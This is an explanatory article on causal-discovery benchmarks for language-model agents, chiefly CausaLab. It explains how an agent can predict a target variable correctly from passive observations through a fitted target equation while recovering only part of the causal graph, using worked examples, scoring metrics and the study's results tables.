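# Why an LLM agent can predict correctly from passive observation without recovering the causal graph

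## What is the difference between solving the task and recovering the causal graph?

In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-5.2-high received passive measurements of a simulated six-variable system and predicted the requested value in 92% of cases. But its account of which variables cause which scored only 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Tests like this one are for *agents*, language models that work through a task in steps. They read data, sometimes run experiments, and then commit to an answer. Because the evaluators built the simulated system, they know exactly what causes what in it, and can grade the agent separately on its answer (what value does this variable take?) and its explanation (which variables produce that value, and what produces those?). An agent can get the answer right and the explanation wrong, though most people would expect the two grades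 to rise and fall together, since a correct prediction usually looks like a sign of understanding. To see how the grades can differ, we need a precise description of what there is to understand, and the standard one is the structural causal model.

### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model*, or SCM, is a set of equations, one per variable. Each equation expresses a variable's value as a function of its direct causes and a term from outside the model. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) reviews the framework for empirical researchers.

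Take a collection of objects with three measurable properties, A, B and C, and a fourth quantity, Y, which the agent has to predict. Suppose these equations govern every object:

- A = a
- B = b + 2A
- C = c + B
- Y = 10 + 3B + C

Y is the *target variable*, and the last line is the *target equation*. (In CausaLab the objects are crystals and the target is a crystal's resonance frequency.) Each lower-case letter is a *base value*, the part of a variable's value that does not come from its causes. The base values a, b and c differ from object to object, but all objects share Y's base value, 10. Yang and colleagues likewise use one base value for frequency across a whole system and different base values for each crystal's other properties.

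An object with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3 therefore has A = 1, B = 2 + 2 = 4, C = 3 + 4 = 7 and Y = 10 + 12 + 7 = 29.

In an SCM, the right side of each equation determines the left side, not the reverse. Rearranging B = b + 2A gives A = (B − b)/2, which is also true of every undisturbed object. But the rearranged equation is not structural, because intervening to raise B does not change A.

The *causal graph* keeps track of these directions and drops the numbers. It has one arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no route along the arrows ever leads back to where it started. The example has four arrows:

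A→B, B→C, B→Y, C→Y

A direct cause is also called a *parent*. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives a strict test for parenthood: one variable is a parent of another if no function that leaves out the first could replace the second's equation. B and C pass this test for Y, but A does not. A still affects Y, because one more unit of A adds 2 to B, which adds 2 to C, and together those increases add 3 × 2 + 2 = 8 to Y. This makes A an *ancestor* of Y, a variable connected to it by a chain of arrows. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counts confusing parents with ancestors among the field's main difficulties, since changing an ancestor usually changes the target whether or not there is a direct arrow between them.

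### Observing and intervening

*Passive observation* means receiving measurements of a system without changing it. For the object above, a passive observer gets the row A = 1, B = 4, C = 7, Y = 29, but not a, b, c or the arrows.

An *intervention* changes something, and there are two kinds that behave differently. A *hard intervention* forces a variable to a value and cuts it off from its causes. In Pearl's notation, do(B = 6) removes the equation for B and sets B to 6 whatever the value of A. The variables that depend on B then change, so C becomes 3 + 6 = 9 and Y becomes 10 + 18 + 9 = 37.

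A *shift intervention* changes only the variable's base value, so its causes still affect it. Setting b to 6 in the same object gives B = 6 + 2 × 1 = 8, then C = 11 and Y = 10 + 24 + 11 = 45. Raising A from 1 to 2 would then raise B to 10, whereas under the hard intervention B would stay at 6. For A, the two interventions are the same because A has no causes.

In *backShift*, Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues (2015) used shift interventions to learn causal structure, and contrasted them with "surgical" interventions, which remove all incoming influence. They describe a shift as an amount added to the variable, so replacing b = 2 with 6 is the same as adding 4. Biology has rough counterparts to both kinds. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives gene knockout as an example of a hard intervention and gene silencing as a softer one that leaves the gene's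 normal regulation in place.

Benchmarks differ in the kind of intervention they offer. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) lets agents make hard interventions. CausaLab uses shift interventions, so an agent that requests a value of 6 for B would read back 8. The agent needs to know why, and the instructions explain it. Interventions are useful because several different graphs can imply the same statistical independences in passive data. Such graphs belong to one *Markov equivalence class*.

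### Scoring the answer and the graph

Evaluators run an agent through many *episodes*, each one a fresh attempt at the task. *Endpoint accuracy* covers the answer alone:

- endpoint accuracy = episodes with a correct final answer ÷ all episodes

For *graph recovery*, the agent writes down the arrows it believes in, and the evaluators compare them with the true ones. An arrow counts as correct only if it joins the right two variables in the right direction. Three of the scores build on each other:

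- precision = correct arrows reported ÷ all arrows reported
- recall = correct arrows reported ÷ all true arrows
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. An agent can't get a good F1 by reporting only the one arrow it is sure of, or by reporting every arrow it can think of. *All-edge F1* covers all the arrows, usually called edges, in the graph. *Target-edge F1* covers only the arrows that point into the target variable. Yang and colleagues call theirs "freq-edge F1" because their target variable is frequency.

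The last score counts mistakes, so lower is better:

- structural Hamming distance (SHD) = missing arrows + extra arrows + reversed arrows

Suppose an agent reports only two arrows for the example system, B→Y and C→Y. Both are correct, so precision is 2/2 = 1. The true graph has four arrows, so recall is 2/4 = 0.5. All-edge F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. The agent reported exactly the true arrows into Y, so target-edge F1 is 1. The agent missed A→B and B→C, so SHD is 2.

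Suppose the agent also has the right numbers in its target equation, Y = 10 + 3B + C. Given a new object with A = 5, B = 10 and C = 11, it correctly computes Y = 10 + 30 + 11 = 51. It will be correct for every other undisturbed object too, whatever the base values, as long as it can see B and C. The arrows A→B and B→C describe how B and C got their values, but the agent needs only the values themselves to calculate Y. Its endpoint accuracy is therefore 100% even though half the graph is missing.

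An agent can also recover the causal graph and still fail the task. For example, it might report all four arrows correctly but believe that Y = 10 + 2B + 2C. It would then answer 32 for the first object, when the true value is 29. The graph scores don't measure the coefficients, so Yang and colleagues score those separately.

Several other reports on the same system show what each score picks up:

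| Arrows reported | Precision | Recall | All-edge F1 | Target-edge F1 | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B→Y, C→Y | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2 |
| A→B, B→C | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 2 |
| B→Y, C→Y, C→B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 2 |
| all four true arrows, plus A→Y | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1 |

An agent that reports A→B and B→C names no cause of Y, yet it ties with the agent that predicts Y perfectly on both all-edge F1 and SHD. Only target-edge F1 distinguishes them. Adding the reversed edge C→B to a report of B→Y and C→Y lowers F1 but doesn't change SHD. F1 counts a reversed edge as two errors, a false edge and a missing one, while SHD, as both CausaLab and Deb and colleagues compute it, counts one error, the same as for leaving the edge out.

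Neither F1 nor SHD has an obvious "bad" value. Deb and colleagues generated random graphs without any data, and these averaged an F1 of about 0.24 on their benchmark because the true graphs had so many arrows that random arrows often matched them. When the true graph has few arrows, an empty graph can get a better SHD than one that contains many of the true arrows, as *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) points out.

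Counting arrows also ignores that some mistakes are more serious than others. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) compares two wrong graphs of a five-variable system, each one arrow away from the true graph (an SHD of 1). With enough data, the graph with an extra arrow still gives the right effect for every intervention, while the graph with a reversed arrow can get eight of these effects wrong.

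### Why evaluators keep the two scores apart

A right answer can come from knowledge of the mechanism, but also from a memorised fact, a lucky guess or a formula that happens to fit.

Memory was the first of these to raise concern about language models. Zečević and colleagues argued in 2023 that such models may be "causal parrots". Their example is altitude and temperature. Someone could learn that altitude affects temperature by measuring both on many mountains and working out the relationship, or by reading the Wikipedia article. A model trained on the article can give the right causal answer without having inferred a cause from data, and it will repeat false causal claims from its training text just as readily.

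Reconstruction tests in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) strongly suggest that language models had memorised widely used benchmark graphs. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced meaningful names such as "smoking" and "cancer" in yes/no causal questions with placeholders, leaving the causal problem unchanged. The accuracy of five small models fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points on questions about interventions, but was essentially unchanged on questions about observed probabilities. Open-weight models from 2025–2026 lost between 5.0 and 9.8 points on the intervention questions. These drops show that part of the models' accuracy depended on familiar words. However, Yu and Zhou scored immediate answers, with no room for reasoning, so the result is weaker evidence about agents that work through data at length.

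Evaluators can keep an agent from relying on memory by testing it on a new system. CausaLab draws a fresh SCM for every episode, and Liu and colleagues label their variables with random strings. Evaluators can also reduce the effect of luck by asking for a particular number, which a random guess will rarely match, instead of a yes/no answer, which it gets right half the time.

A fitted formula is harder to rule out, because an agent can fit one even to a completely new system. The agent that reported only B→Y and C→Y did not need to remember anything or guess. Yang and colleagues concluded that some of the correct predictions in their own experiments also came from an equation fitted to the target alone. Evaluators who look only at the answers cannot tell such an agent from one that knows all four arrows, so they also have to ask for the graph.

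Newer benchmarks still grade task success and the agent's causal account separately. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to repair a failing simulated production system. It re-simulates the proposed repair to see if it works, checks the agent's causal account separately, and accepts only results that pass both checks. Claude Opus 5.5 found a working repair for 36.5% of the full set of 540 systems, and at a similar rate in a smaller evaluation set. On the smaller set, only 17% of its results passed both checks, so about half of its working repairs came with a causal account that failed.

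## What did the CausaLab experiments find?

The 92% and the 0.47 both come from one CausaLab condition, in which each system had six variables and the agent received 20 passive records and no experiments. Yang and colleagues also varied the number of records and experiments, the size of the system and the model. The two scores change quite differently across those conditions.

### How an episode works

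The agent works in a laboratory on an invented planet, where "quantum crystals" have properties such as temperature, pH and conductivity. The laboratory runs on DiscoveryWorld, an existing game-like environment for testing scientific-discovery agents, so the agent has to move around, open dialogs and operate machines. Because each episode has its own SCM, temperature may affect conductivity in one episode and be unrelated to it in the next.

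Suppose the crystals obey the four equations of the example system, with Y as the frequency. The agent may start with records of earlier crystals, such as A = 1, B = 4, C = 7, Y = 29.

If the episode allows experiments, the agent can then use a machine called the property manipulator, which holds another crystal. The agent chooses one property, changes its base value (a shift intervention), and reads all the properties and the frequency. Changing c from 3 to 5 on a crystal with the values above would raise C from 7 to 9 and Y from 29 to 31, while A and B would not change. The agent can never set the frequency directly.

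Finally, the agent goes to the reactor, which holds a different crystal governed by the same equations. The agent can see this crystal's properties but not its frequency. It has to work out the frequency and set the reactor to within a tolerance of that value. Once it opens the reactor, the manipulator locks.

At every step the agent also fills in a structured record that includes a hypothesis, made up of a list of arrows, an equation for frequency, and the coefficients. In an example hypothesis on the project's web page, *Can an LLM agent discover a causal law*, radiation affects temperature, temperature affects conductivity, and conductivity affects frequency, with frequency equal to a base value plus a multiple of conductivity. A parser turns this *stated hypothesis* into a graph, and nothing else the agent writes affects the graph scores.

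In this format, the frequency equation must contain exactly the properties with an arrow into frequency, and the agent must complete the equation before it turns to the reactor. So an agent that follows the rules must write down the arrows into frequency, but it can reach the reactor without writing any arrows between the other properties.

Yang and colleagues instructed the agents to derive the equation by causal reasoning rather than by fitting a curve to the data. For episodes without experiments, they told the agents to give as much structure as the records would support and to "be explicit about what remains ambiguous". But the list of arrows has no way to mark an arrow as doubtful.

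### Accuracy and graph recovery with and without experiments

The systems have three to seven variables, including frequency, with 50 graphs at each size and one run per graph. To compare kinds of evidence, Yang and colleagues used systems of four and six variables and two OpenAI models, the small GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2-high (GPT-5.2 set to high reasoning effort).

In the *observation-only* regime, the agent received only records. In the *mixed* regime, it received three or five records and then ran experiments it chose itself, up to a limit. Two other conditions were an intervention-only regime, where both models' graph scores were poor, and a control in which agents received ready-made experimental results. In the four- and five-variable systems of the main experiments, the agents left about half of their allowed experiments unused.

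| Variables | Evidence | GPT-5.2-high accuracy | GPT-5.2-high all-edge F1 | GPT-5-mini accuracy | GPT-5-mini all-edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 records | 90% | 0.469 | 30% | 0.265 |
| 6 | 10 records | 86% | 0.471 | 20% | 0.260 |
| 6 | 20 records | 92% | 0.471 | 14% | 0.272 |
| 6 | 5 records + 5 experiments | 74% | 0.793 | 26% | 0.434 |
| 6 | 5 records + 10 experiments | 72% | 0.793 | 16% | 0.376 |
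| 6 | 5 records + 20 experiments | 80% | 0.799 | 26% | 0.428 |
| 4 | 3 records | 100% | 0.648 | 60% | 0.598 |
| 4 | 6 records | 100% | 0.648 | 72% | 0.625 |
| 4 | 12 records | 100% | 0.648 | 72% | 0.626 |
| 4 | 3 records + 3 experiments | 96% | 0.958 | 62% | 0.723 |
| 4 | 3 records + 6 experiments | 96% | 0.949 | 64% | 0.721 |
| 4 | 3 records + 12 experiments | 96% | 0.960 | 66% | 0.726 |

For GPT-5.2-high, extra records made almost no difference. With six variables, going from 5 records to 20 added one correct answer in 50 and changed F1 by 0.002. With four variables, F1 stayed at 0.648 regardless of the number of records. Experiments helped much more. On the six-variable systems, allowing the model up to five experiments raised F1 from 0.469 to 0.793, and allowing up to 20 barely improved on that.

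Accuracy, by contrast, was lower when the agent could run experiments. On six variables, GPT-5.2-high got 92% with 20 records and 80% with 5 records and up to 20 experiments. That difference is only six correct answers (46 against 40), which could easily be chance. But at both sizes, every condition that mixed records with experiments scored below every observation-only condition, so the loss is probably real.

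This doesn't quite fit the project page, which says mixed regimes reach better graphs "at comparable or better task accuracy". That description is fair for GPT-5.2-high on four variables, where the accuracies are 96% and 100%. It is also fair for GPT-5-mini on four variables if the comparison starts from the same three records, since up to 12 experiments raised its accuracy from 60% to 66%. But it overstates GPT-5.2-high's mixed-regime accuracy on six variables.

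Whether passive observation is enough to solve the task depends on the model as well as on the data. With 20 records, GPT-5.2-high answered almost every six-variable episode correctly, while GPT-5-mini answered only 14% correctly. GPT-5-mini scored higher with fewer records, at 30% with 5 and 20% with 10, but the drop from 30% to 14% is eight answers, which is borderline statistically. On four variables, more records seemed to help GPT-5-mini, whose accuracy rose from 60% with 3 records to 74% with 24.

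### What the low graph score consists of

An F1 of 0.47 could mean that a graph includes many false arrows, or that its arrows are true but many others are missing, so we need precision and recall to distinguish the two cases.

| Model | Variables | Evidence | Precision | Recall | Target-edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-high | 6 | 20 records | 1.000 | 0.316 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2-high | 6 | 5 records + 20 experiments | 0.889 | 0.778 | 0.957 |
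| GPT-5.2-high | 4 | 12 records | 1.000 | 0.488 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2-high | 4 | 3 records + 12 experiments | 0.974 | 0.956 | 0.992 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6 | 20 records | 0.812 | 0.174 | 0.584 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6 | 5 records + 20 experiments | 0.841 | 0.320 | 0.676 |

With 20 records on six variables, GPT-5.2-high had a precision of 1.00, so every arrow it reported was correct. Its target-edge F1 was also 1.00, so it identified exactly the right parents of frequency. The low score comes entirely from recall, because the model left out about two thirds of the true arrows.

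The number of arrows the agent reported may help show which ones it left out, because it is close to the number of parents frequency is likely to have. The six-variable graphs have 8.82 arrows on average, and the agent reported 0.316 of them, or about 2.8 per graph. Six variables make 15 pairs, five of which include frequency. Frequency has no outgoing arrows in these graphs, so any arrow in those five pairs points into it. If the arrows are spread evenly over the pairs, frequency has 8.82 × 5/15, or about 2.9 parents.

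So the model reported about as many arrows as frequency has parents, and it reported all of the parents, which means it reported almost no other arrows. The counts are also close on four variables, where the graphs have 4.54 arrows on average. There the model reported about 2.2 arrows, and the expected number of parents is about 2.3.

This inference relies on averages, not a count of the arrows in each episode, and averages of ratios don't multiply exactly. The harmonic mean of 1.00 and 0.316 is 0.48, while the published F1 is 0.471, because the published figure averages the F1 scores of separate episodes. The inference also assumes that the arrows are evenly spread. But the two estimates agree closely at both sizes, and another published score supports the inference. Yang and colleagues also graded how well agents identified the *root* variables, those with no parents. An agent that reports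 no arrows among the properties makes every property look like a root. On six variables, GPT-5.2-high's F1 for roots was between 0.31 and 0.33 with records alone, and between 0.69 and 0.77 once it could experiment.

With four variables, GPT-5.2-high averaged a recall of 0.49 and an all-edge F1 of 0.65. The agent that reported only B→Y and C→Y for the example system had nearly the same scores, 0.50 and 0.67.

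The project page summarizes the result as "The right number, the wrong graph," but for these runs "incomplete" would be a better word than "wrong". The instructions called for as much structure as the records would support, and the format had no way to distinguish "no effect" from "can't tell", so leaving out doubtful arrows was reasonable. There is still a case for "wrong", because a missing arrow in a finished causal graph means that one variable has no direct effect on another. On that reading, GPT-5.2-high's graphs got about six real effects wrong in each six-variable system.

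The mixed regime produced more false arrows, where the agent asserts an effect that isn't there. With 5 records and up to 20 experiments, a precision of 0.889 and a recall of 0.778 imply roughly 6.9 true arrows and 0.9 false ones per graph. Even so, the mixed regime's graphs were much closer to the truth overall.

Some of those mistakes were about the parents of frequency. The model had always named these parents correctly with 5 records and no experiments, but now target-edge F1 fell to 0.957. A wrong set of parents usually gives a wrong answer, so these mistakes probably account for part of the lost accuracy.

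It can't account for the failures in the observation-only runs. GPT-5.2-high got 4 of 50 episodes wrong with 20 records, yet its score for the coefficients in the frequency equation was also 1.00. Unless that average excluded the failed episodes, the model had the right parents and the right coefficients and still set the reactor wrongly. It may have had the wrong base value, made an arithmetic error or operated the machine incorrectly.

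On six variables with 20 records, GPT-5-mini reported even fewer true arrows, about 1.5 per graph, and nearly a fifth of the arrows it reported were false. Its target-edge F1 was 0.58, so it often had the wrong parents for frequency. Its answers and its graphs were both poor. Only the model that could get the frequency equation right combined high accuracy with a low graph score.

### Larger systems and other models

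In their main comparison across sizes, Yang and colleagues gave every agent 2 records and up to four experiments per property, for a maximum of 8 experiments with three variables and 24 with seven. They also tested Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning first. Each cell below gives accuracy, then SHD (lower is better).

| Variables | Average true arrows | GPT-5.2-high | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5, thinking | Qwen3.5, no thinking |
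|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.56 | 100%, 0.00 | 90%, 0.46 | 96%, 0.90 | 72%, 1.06 |
| 4 | 4.54 | 94%, 0.39 | 48%, 1.77 | 52%, 3.18 | 52%, 3.52 |
| 5 | 7.26 | 92%, 1.32 | 18%, 3.54 | 36%, 5.04 | 22%, 4.84 |
| 6 | 8.82 | 80%, 2.66 | 24%, 5.49 | 34%, 6.62 | 20%, 7.62 |
| 7 | 10.26 | 64%, 4.76 | 16%, 7.51 | 36%, 9.08 | 22%, 10.80 |

GPT-5.2-high was perfect on both scores with three variables. With seven, it answered 64% of episodes correctly and made 4.76 errors per graph, out of about ten arrows, but its target-edge F1 was still 0.92. Accuracy falls faster than F1 because one missing parent is enough to make an answer wrong but only partly lowers the F1 for that episode.

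SHD grows partly because larger graphs have more arrows to get wrong. But the model's all-edge F1, which doesn't depend on graph size in the same way, also fell, from 1.00 with three variables to 0.84 with six and 0.75 with seven.

GPT-5.2-high leads on both scores at every size, but the two scores rank the other models differently. Qwen3.5 with thinking answered more episodes correctly than GPT-5-mini at all five sizes, though its SHD was worse at all five. With seven variables, it had more than twice GPT-5-mini's accuracy (36% against 16%) and made about 1.6 more errors per graph.

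The most extreme case is Qwen3.5 without thinking on seven variables. An agent that reported no arrows would have an average SHD of 10.26, because it would miss every true arrow. Qwen3.5 averaged 10.80, which is slightly worse, but still set the reactor correctly in 22% of episodes. All of these agents could experiment, so correct answers with wrong graphs aren't limited to passive observation.

### The limits of the evidence

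These results come from small artificial systems, nearly all with linear equations. Yang and colleagues also tested quadratic equations, hidden disturbances and graphs in which frequency affects other variables, but mostly on four-variable systems and with GPT-5-mini. They present CausaLab as a controlled stress test and make no claim about causal reasoning in real science.

One run per graph is also weak evidence for any single accuracy figure. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol three times on the same 54 failing production systems, and it produced an acceptable repair and explanation in 43%, 22% and 31% of them. The variation between runs depends on the task, but swings of that size are a reason not to give much weight to the difference between 86% and 92%. The graph scores in the observation-only runs look much steadier. GPT-5.2-high had the same recall, to three decimals, with 5, 10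 and 20 records.

Newer models have replaced all the models in the study. Yang and colleagues released the environment, prompts and graphs, so others can repeat the experiments, but the description of the release includes no results for later models. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks with different tasks.

Liu and colleagues, who call CausaLab the closest benchmark to their own, tested GPT-6 Astra and other recent models. On a fixed set of 15 systems, GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right direct causes every time. Their task is harder than CausaLab's in some ways, because outcomes are noisy, effects vary in strength between instances, and every observation and experiment has a price. But the model only has to find the direct causes of the target and the size of their effects, which GPT-5.2-high already got right in CausaLab from records alone. The arrows GPT-5.2-high left out were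 among the other variables, and GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on direct causes doesn't show whether it would find those arrows.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller gap between repairs and explanations in GPT-6 Astra than in Claude Opus 5.5. Averaged over three runs, GPT-6 Astra found a working repair in 53% of systems, and a working repair with an adequate causal account in 43%. Across all twelve models they tested, only 55% of working repairs came with a correct account. Models had to identify which signal marks the hidden cause, which signals are misleading, and whether each effective control raises or lowers the outcome. An agent can do this without drawing a graph, so comparing the 55% with CausaLab's 0.47 doesn't show whether newer models have narrowed the gap.

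## Why is observation enough to get the answer right?

GPT-5.2-high could leave out most of the arrows between the properties and still answer correctly because the task doesn't depend on those arrows. An agent that can see all the other variables needs only the target equation, which it can work out from a few records.

### Working out the target equation

In the example system, B = b + 2A, C = c + B and Y = 10 + 3B + C. Suppose an agent knows none of this. It knows only that Y is a linear function of some or all of the other variables, and it has records of four undisturbed objects:

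| Object | A | B | C | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 33 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 27 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 36 |

The agent can write the unknown equation as Y = k + pA + qB + rC and put each record into it:

- k + p + 2q + 2r = 18
- k + 2p + 5q + 8r = 33
- k + 4q + 5r = 27
- k + 3p + 6q + 8r = 36

Subtracting the top equation from each of the others removes k:

- p + 3q + 6r = 15
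- −p + 2q + 3r = 9
- 2p + 4q + 6r = 18

Halving the bottom line gives p + 2q + 3r = 9. This matches the middle line except for the sign of p, so p must be 0. That leaves 3q + 6r = 15 and 2q + 3r = 9, whose only solution is q = 3 and r = 1. Object 1 then gives k = 18 − 6 − 2 = 10.

The agent now has the true target equation, Y = 10 + 3B + C. For a new object with A = 2, B = 7 and C = 9, it correctly predicts Y = 10 + 21 + 9 = 40 without using the arrows A→B and B→C.

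The same calculation identifies the parents of Y. According to CausaLab's instructions, certain properties determine the frequency, so an agent can read each non-zero coefficient as an arrow into frequency. In the example, this gives only B→Y and C→Y. A's coefficient is zero once B and C are in the equation, so the agent can leave A out. An agent that compared the variables two at a time might add a false arrow from A to Y, because A affects Y through B and C, and A and Y tend to rise together in these four records, with a correlation of about 0.68.

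Yang and colleagues discouraged curve-fitting, but in an observation-only episode the coefficients have to come from the records.

According to *Can an LLM agent discover a causal law*, the CausaLab project page, "correlations are enough to extrapolate a number", and the observation-only agent "guesses well without knowing why". "Guesses" is too harsh, because the agent has solved the equations above. It has exactly recovered one of the system's four equations but is missing the equations for A, B and C.

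### When prediction needs no graph

The method works under conditions that CausaLab's standard episodes meet and many real systems don't.

**The agent must see all the parents of the target.** If C were hidden, the agent could replace it with c + B, which gives Y = 10 + 4B + c. But c differs from object to object, and the agent can't see it. Even the best possible formula would be off by the difference between an object's c and the average c.

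**No hidden variable may affect both the target and the visible variables.** *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) calls the general version of this assumption *causal sufficiency*, meaning that every common cause of the measured variables is itself measured. Suppose a hidden quantity H adds the same amount to B and to Y. A high B is then partly a sign of a high H, so the fitted coefficient of B is above its true value of 3. If H and b vary equally and independently, a fit to many records gives B a coefficient of 3.5 and A a coefficient of −1, although A is not a parent of Y. The formula would still be useful for predicting similar objects, but it would no longer be exact or have coefficients that describe what causes Y.

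The old and new objects must have the same target equation. If the base value of Y were 12 in the new object instead of 10, the prediction would be 2 too low, and the agent could not detect the error from A, B or C. CausaLab prevents this by keeping the coefficients and base value for frequency the same throughout an episode.

**The other variables must vary independently enough.** Suppose c were 0 in every recorded object. B and C would then always be equal, so 10 + 3B + C, 10 + 4B and 10 + 4C would fit the records equally well. For the new object, with B = 7 and C = 9, these formulas give 40, 38 and 46. More records with c = 0 wouldn't help. In CausaLab, the properties' base values differ between crystals, which helps to separate the properties' effects.

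**The agent must know the form of the equation.** Four suitably varied records determine the four numbers in a linear equation and fit it perfectly, even if the true relationship is curved. The agent needs a fifth record to find out that it has the wrong kind of equation. CausaLab avoids this problem by telling agents whether the equations are linear or quadratic.

Even when all five conditions hold, they only let the agent predict Y from the values of A, B and C. To predict how changing A would affect Y, the agent also needs to know how A affects B and C.

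### How three records could be enough

In a linear system with four variables, the target equation has four unknowns, counting the intercept, so the method above needs four records to solve it. GPT-5.2-high had only three, yet it answered all 50 four-variable episodes correctly and also got the coefficients right. With six variables, and therefore six unknowns, it answered 90% of episodes correctly with five records, again one fewer than the method needs.

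Without the fourth record in the example, infinitely many equations fit the data. Here are four of them:

| Equation that fits objects 1–3 exactly | Prediction for A = 2, B = 7, C = 9 |
|---|---|
| Y = 10 + 3B + C | 40 |
| Y = 7.8 + 0.6A + 4.8B | 42.6 |
| Y = 13.67 − A + 2.67C (rounded) | 35.7 |
| Y = 21 − 3A − 6B + 6C | 27 |

One possible explanation is that the agents had another reading. An experiment crystal sits in the property manipulator from the start, and Yang and colleagues list both its properties and its frequency as observable. Their instructions describe a "baseline" entry, taken before any interventions, as the first item in the agent's data "if available". They also mention that the manipulator's usage counter may start at zero, which suggests the machine is present even when the agent can't run experiments. An agent that read the crystal without changing it would have a fourth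 record with four variables and a sixth with six, which is exactly the number it needs.

The intervention-only results fit this explanation. On four variables, GPT-5.2-high also got every answer right with no records and at most three experiments. A baseline reading and one change to each of the three properties would again give four readings.

The other possibility is that the coefficients are small whole numbers and the agent took advantage of this. If the agent assumes that p, q and r are non-negative whole numbers, only the correct equation fits the first three records. In the sample data in CausaLab's instructions, pressure falls by 53 (from 103 to 50) while frequency falls by 159 (from 610 to 451), which is exactly 3 for each unit of pressure. A sample equation in the same instructions also has small whole-number coefficients, 2 and 1. But these examples illustrate the answer format,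 so they are weak evidence about the systems in the experiments.

The extra reading is the simpler explanation because it requires no assumption about the coefficients. The agents' logs could show which explanation is right, since each agent had to list all the data it had collected at every step. If the agents did rely on round numbers, they wouldn't succeed with so few records on real measurements, where coefficients are rarely whole numbers. The broader explanation doesn't depend on which is right, because GPT-5.2-high was just as accurate with 6 and 12 records on four variables, which is more than enough to solve for four unknowns.

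### Noisy data and the Markov blanket

CausaLab's standard systems have no noise, so a correct equation fits every record exactly. Real measurements have errors, and even a small error can change the solution when there are only as many records as unknowns. If the Y value of object 4 were 37 instead of 36, solving the same four equations would give about Y = 9.08 + 0.25A + 3.75B + 0.58C. The prediction for the new object would be 41.1, still close to 40. But A would have a non-zero coefficient, so the agent could mistake it for a parent of Y.

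The usual remedy is to run a *regression* on more records. Least-squares regression chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. If the noise in Y is unrelated to A, B and C, its effects tend to cancel out as records accumulate, and the coefficients approach their true values of 0, 3 and 1. The agent still doesn't need to know how A, B and C affect each other.

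Noise also makes it less obvious which variables are worth using. An agent should use the target's *Markov blanket*, the smallest set of variables such that, once the agent knows their values, learning any other variable won't improve its prediction of the target. Averin and colleagues explain that the blanket consists of the target's parents, its children (direct effects) and the children's other parents, called "spouses".

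In the example, Y has no children, so its Markov blanket is just its parents, B and C. The blanket of B is its parent A and its children C and Y. An agent predicting B in a noisy version of the system would therefore do best by using Y, even though Y has no effect on B.

In an example from *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018), the blanket of lung cancer contains two causes (smoking and genetics), two effects (coughing and fatigue) and one spouse (allergy). A patient's cough is evidence of cancer even though coughing doesn't cause it. Allergy belongs in the blanket because it also causes coughing, which makes a cough weaker evidence of cancer in a patient with an allergy.

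*Markov Blanket Discovery using Minimum Message Length* (Li, Korb and Allison, 2021) describes a target's Markov blanket as the best set of variables for predicting it, but points out that the blanket does not show how the target is connected to those variables. An agent could know that coughing and smoking both help to predict cancer without knowing which is a cause and which is an effect. The blanket of a single target can also be inferred much more efficiently than the whole graph, according to *Causal Discovery by Telling Apart Parents and Children* (2018).

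In CausaLab's standard graphs, the target variable, frequency, has no effects, so its Markov blanket contains only its parents. An agent that finds the best predictors of frequency has therefore also found its direct causes, which helps explain GPT-5.2-high's perfect target-edge F1 in the observation-only runs. In a noisy system where the target had visible effects, the same approach would mix causes with effects.

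*A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026) explains that when some variables are hidden, the Markov blanket also includes variables connected to the target or its children through hidden common causes, along with the parents of those variables. Some of the best predictors may therefore be neither causes nor effects of the target.

### Testing the explanation

If accuracy depends mainly on the target equation, then making that equation harder to learn should reduce accuracy even when the agent still finds most of the arrows. Obscuring the rest of the graph should reduce graph recovery without affecting accuracy. Yang and colleagues ran three controls relevant to these predictions. All three used GPT-5-mini in the mixed regime, so they are only indirect evidence about GPT-5.2-high's observation-only runs. Each condition had 50 episodes, with two records and up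 to 12 experiments on four variables or 20 on six.

#### Quadratic equations

In one control, Yang and colleagues kept the same 50 four-variable graphs but replaced the linear equations with quadratic ones, in which each parent contributes a linear and a squared term. With three possible parents, this raises the number of unknowns in the target equation from four to seven.

| Equations | Accuracy | Target-weight F1 | Target-edge F1 | All-edge F1 |
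|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 48% | 0.589 | 0.812 | 0.793 |
| Quadratic | 24% | 0.251 | 0.741 | 0.736 |

*Target-weight F1*, which Yang and colleagues call "freq-weight F1", measures whether the coefficients in the target equation are right. It fell by more than half and accuracy fell by exactly half, while the two edge scores fell only slightly. The project page describes all-edge F1 as holding steady or rising, but the published table shows a small drop.

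Arrows are easier to find than coefficients in a quadratic system. Suppose B contributes uB² + wB to Y, and an agent raises B from 2 to 4 while the other parents stay the same. If Y changes, B must affect it. But the change equals 12u + 2w, and many pairs of u and w give the same total. The agent needs at least one more value of B to determine u and w, and it can't calculate Y for a new object without them.

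#### Hidden disturbances

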